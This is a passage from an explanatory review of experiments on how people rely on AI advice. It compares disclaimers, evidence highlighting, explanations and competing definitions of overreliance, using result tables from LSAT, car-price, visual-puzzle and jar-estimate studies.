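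Participants also rated their confidence before and after the advice. On the LSAT questions, their confidence rose more when they followed wrong advice or rejected right advice than when they followed right advice or rejected wrong advice. The disclaimer partly corrected this, as people who saw it and followed the AI gained less confidence after wrong advice than after right advice. With highlighting, confidence rose significantly more when people chose wrongly whether to follow the advice than when they chose correctly. People who saw highlighting also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful.

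The disclaimer added little time. Implicit answers took much longer, especially for the jars, where the time people spent on the advice, relative to their first answer, was nearly twice that of the ordinary group.

### More detail about car prices

Bo and colleagues' highlighting gave people more information about the advice but did not clearly help them judge it. In November 2026, Mishra and colleagues found the same with used-car prices. Sixty people saw each version of the AI's advice.

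| Display | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overruled | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% | 0.31 |
| With separate assessments of photos and specifications | 72% | 36% | 63.1% | 0.24 |
| With an explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% | 0.33 |
| With both | 77% | 35% | 66.9% | 0.38 |

The fullest display raised accuracy by about five percentage points, a statistically significant gain, but people caught fewer of the AI's errors. They did better because they followed the AI more, and it was right 75% of the time. Copying all its answers would have scored higher than any of the four groups did. Across the groups, people overruled right advice more than twice as often as wrong advice.

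When the separate assessments agreed, people who could see them followed 80% of the right advice and overruled only 25% of the wrong advice. People who couldn't see them followed 71% of the right advice and overruled 37.5% of the wrong advice. Both assessments came from the same model and could share the same mistakes, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

In real systems, disagreement can be a sign of error, but in this experiment it was not. Participants also got no feedback, so the experiment doesn't show whether people could learn to use disagreement this way.

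### Different help for different tasks

Explanations had a much larger effect in one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, published in April 2026. In it, 80 students each answered ten LSAT questions with advice from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six. The students saw the advice from the start, in one of four forms.

| Form of advice | Right advice followed | Right answer when AI wrong | Accuracy |
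|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With a probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The AI's explanations helped people both when it was right and when it was wrong, so they would raise accuracy however often it erred. The group that saw explanations was also the only one to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%. The AI's probabilities were a poor guide because it often gave very high ones to wrong answers.

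The results were different for visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing piece of a pattern. Another 100 students attempted ten each, again with an AI that was right on six. Accuracy was 25% without AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% with it, and the form of the advice made no significant difference. When the AI was wrong, students who saw its written explanation found the right answer 16% of the time, compared with 38% for those who saw probabilities, but this gap could be due to chance. In a study of 27 students, explanations for the same kind of puzzle raised confidence without raising accuracy.

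The paper concludes that designers should match the help to the task. One suggested reason is that a written argument suits a question about an argument, while visual patterns are hard to describe in words. This is plausible, but the task wasn't the only difference. The puzzles used older models, and the probabilities were spread over several options instead of concentrated on one. Each group had only 20 students, and each student saw four wrong answers. The paper also reports identical test statistics for accuracy on the LSAT questions and for catching the AI's errors, so one set may be a copying mistake.

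The type of explanation may matter as much as the task. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, explanations that cited specific evidence from a quiz question, which people could check, increased appropriate switching by 12%.

### Why similar experiments disagree

Two of these experiments used LSAT questions and explanations from an OpenAI model, yet Bo and colleagues' participants followed more than half of the wrong advice that contradicted them, even though it came with an explanation. The students in the April 2026 study used explanations much more successfully. Several differences could account for this:

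| | Bo and colleagues | April 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Online workers | Science and engineering students |
| Model | GPT-4o | ChatGPT-5 |
| Wrong advice | Produced on purpose | The model's own mistakes |
| Payment for accuracy | At most 26 cents in total | 10 shekels per right answer |
| First judgment | Before the advice | None |

Mistakes that researchers plant in an AI's advice can be easier or harder to catch than real ones. In Rastogi and colleagues' experiment, extra time helped people reject planted errors but not the AI's own. Experimenters also usually make the AI wrong far more often than a good system would be, which makes any tool that encourages doubt look more useful. Seven of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a simulated AI.

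Twenty of the 22 relied on people without relevant expertise, and nearly half used tasks that had little to do with what the participants knew. These participants may make less effort than professionals, and they have less knowledge to check the advice with. In the 2026 meta-analysis, online workers gained less from AI than other participants did, but the 2024 meta-analysis found no significant difference.

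Most experiments are also short. Bo and colleagues' participants typically finished in under ten minutes, which is too little time to learn an AI's weaknesses or to start ignoring a warning. A tool may therefore seem less or more effective than it would be in daily use.

Bo and colleagues asked participants for a first judgment before showing them the AI's answer, so they tested what a disclaimer adds for people who have already thought about the question. The disclaimer's effect may be larger or smaller for people who see the AI's answer immediately. They also paid for both answers, so an unsure participant could improve the chance of earning something by switching.

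### When the measure decides the verdict

Researchers can also reach opposite conclusions from the same decisions. Raees and Papangelis describe three ways of classifying them, which they call the traditional, appropriateness and dominance views:

| First judgment | AI's advice | Final decision | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
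| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |

In the last row, someone corrects a mistake by following good advice. This is appropriate under the traditional view and a beneficial kind of overreliance under the dominance view. Ten of the 22 studies used the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view.

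The review lists cognitive forcing among the methods that improve appropriate reliance, citing the meal-replacement experiment. The experiment supports this in that people copied the AI's mistakes less often, but forcing had no significant effect on accuracy over all the meals.

Bo and colleagues' jar estimates show the problem within a single experiment. People could move their estimates part of the way towards the advice, so the researchers had to decide how much movement counted as following it. The table shows how often people followed advice that was no better than their first estimate.

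| What counts as following | Ordinary | Disclaimer | Implicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any real movement towards the advice | 85% | 78% | 57% |
| Moving at least 99% of the way | 32% | 21% | 33% |

Implicit answers significantly reduced overreliance by the first definition but not the second, and the reverse was true of the disclaimer. People who had to work out the AI's estimate ignored it completely more often, while those who read the disclaimer adopted it in full less often.

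A tool can appear to reduce overreliance on one measure and increase it on another. In an invented example, an AI gives wrong advice on 100 two-choice questions, and a training course makes people better at answering them without the AI.

| | Without the course | With the course |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 60 | 80 |
| Right answers given up after the advice | 15 | 24 |
| Final answer wrong | 55 | 44 |
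| Overreliance, traditional view | 55% | 44% |
| Right first answers given up, appropriateness view | 25% | 30% |

The traditional measure counts all wrong final answers, including those people would have given without the AI. By this measure, the course reduced overreliance by 11 points. The appropriateness measure counts only the cases where people started with the right answer, and in those cases they switched to the AI's wrong answer slightly more often with the course. The course is still worthwhile because people end up with 56 right answers instead of 45, but it improved their own judgment and did not help them resist bad advice.
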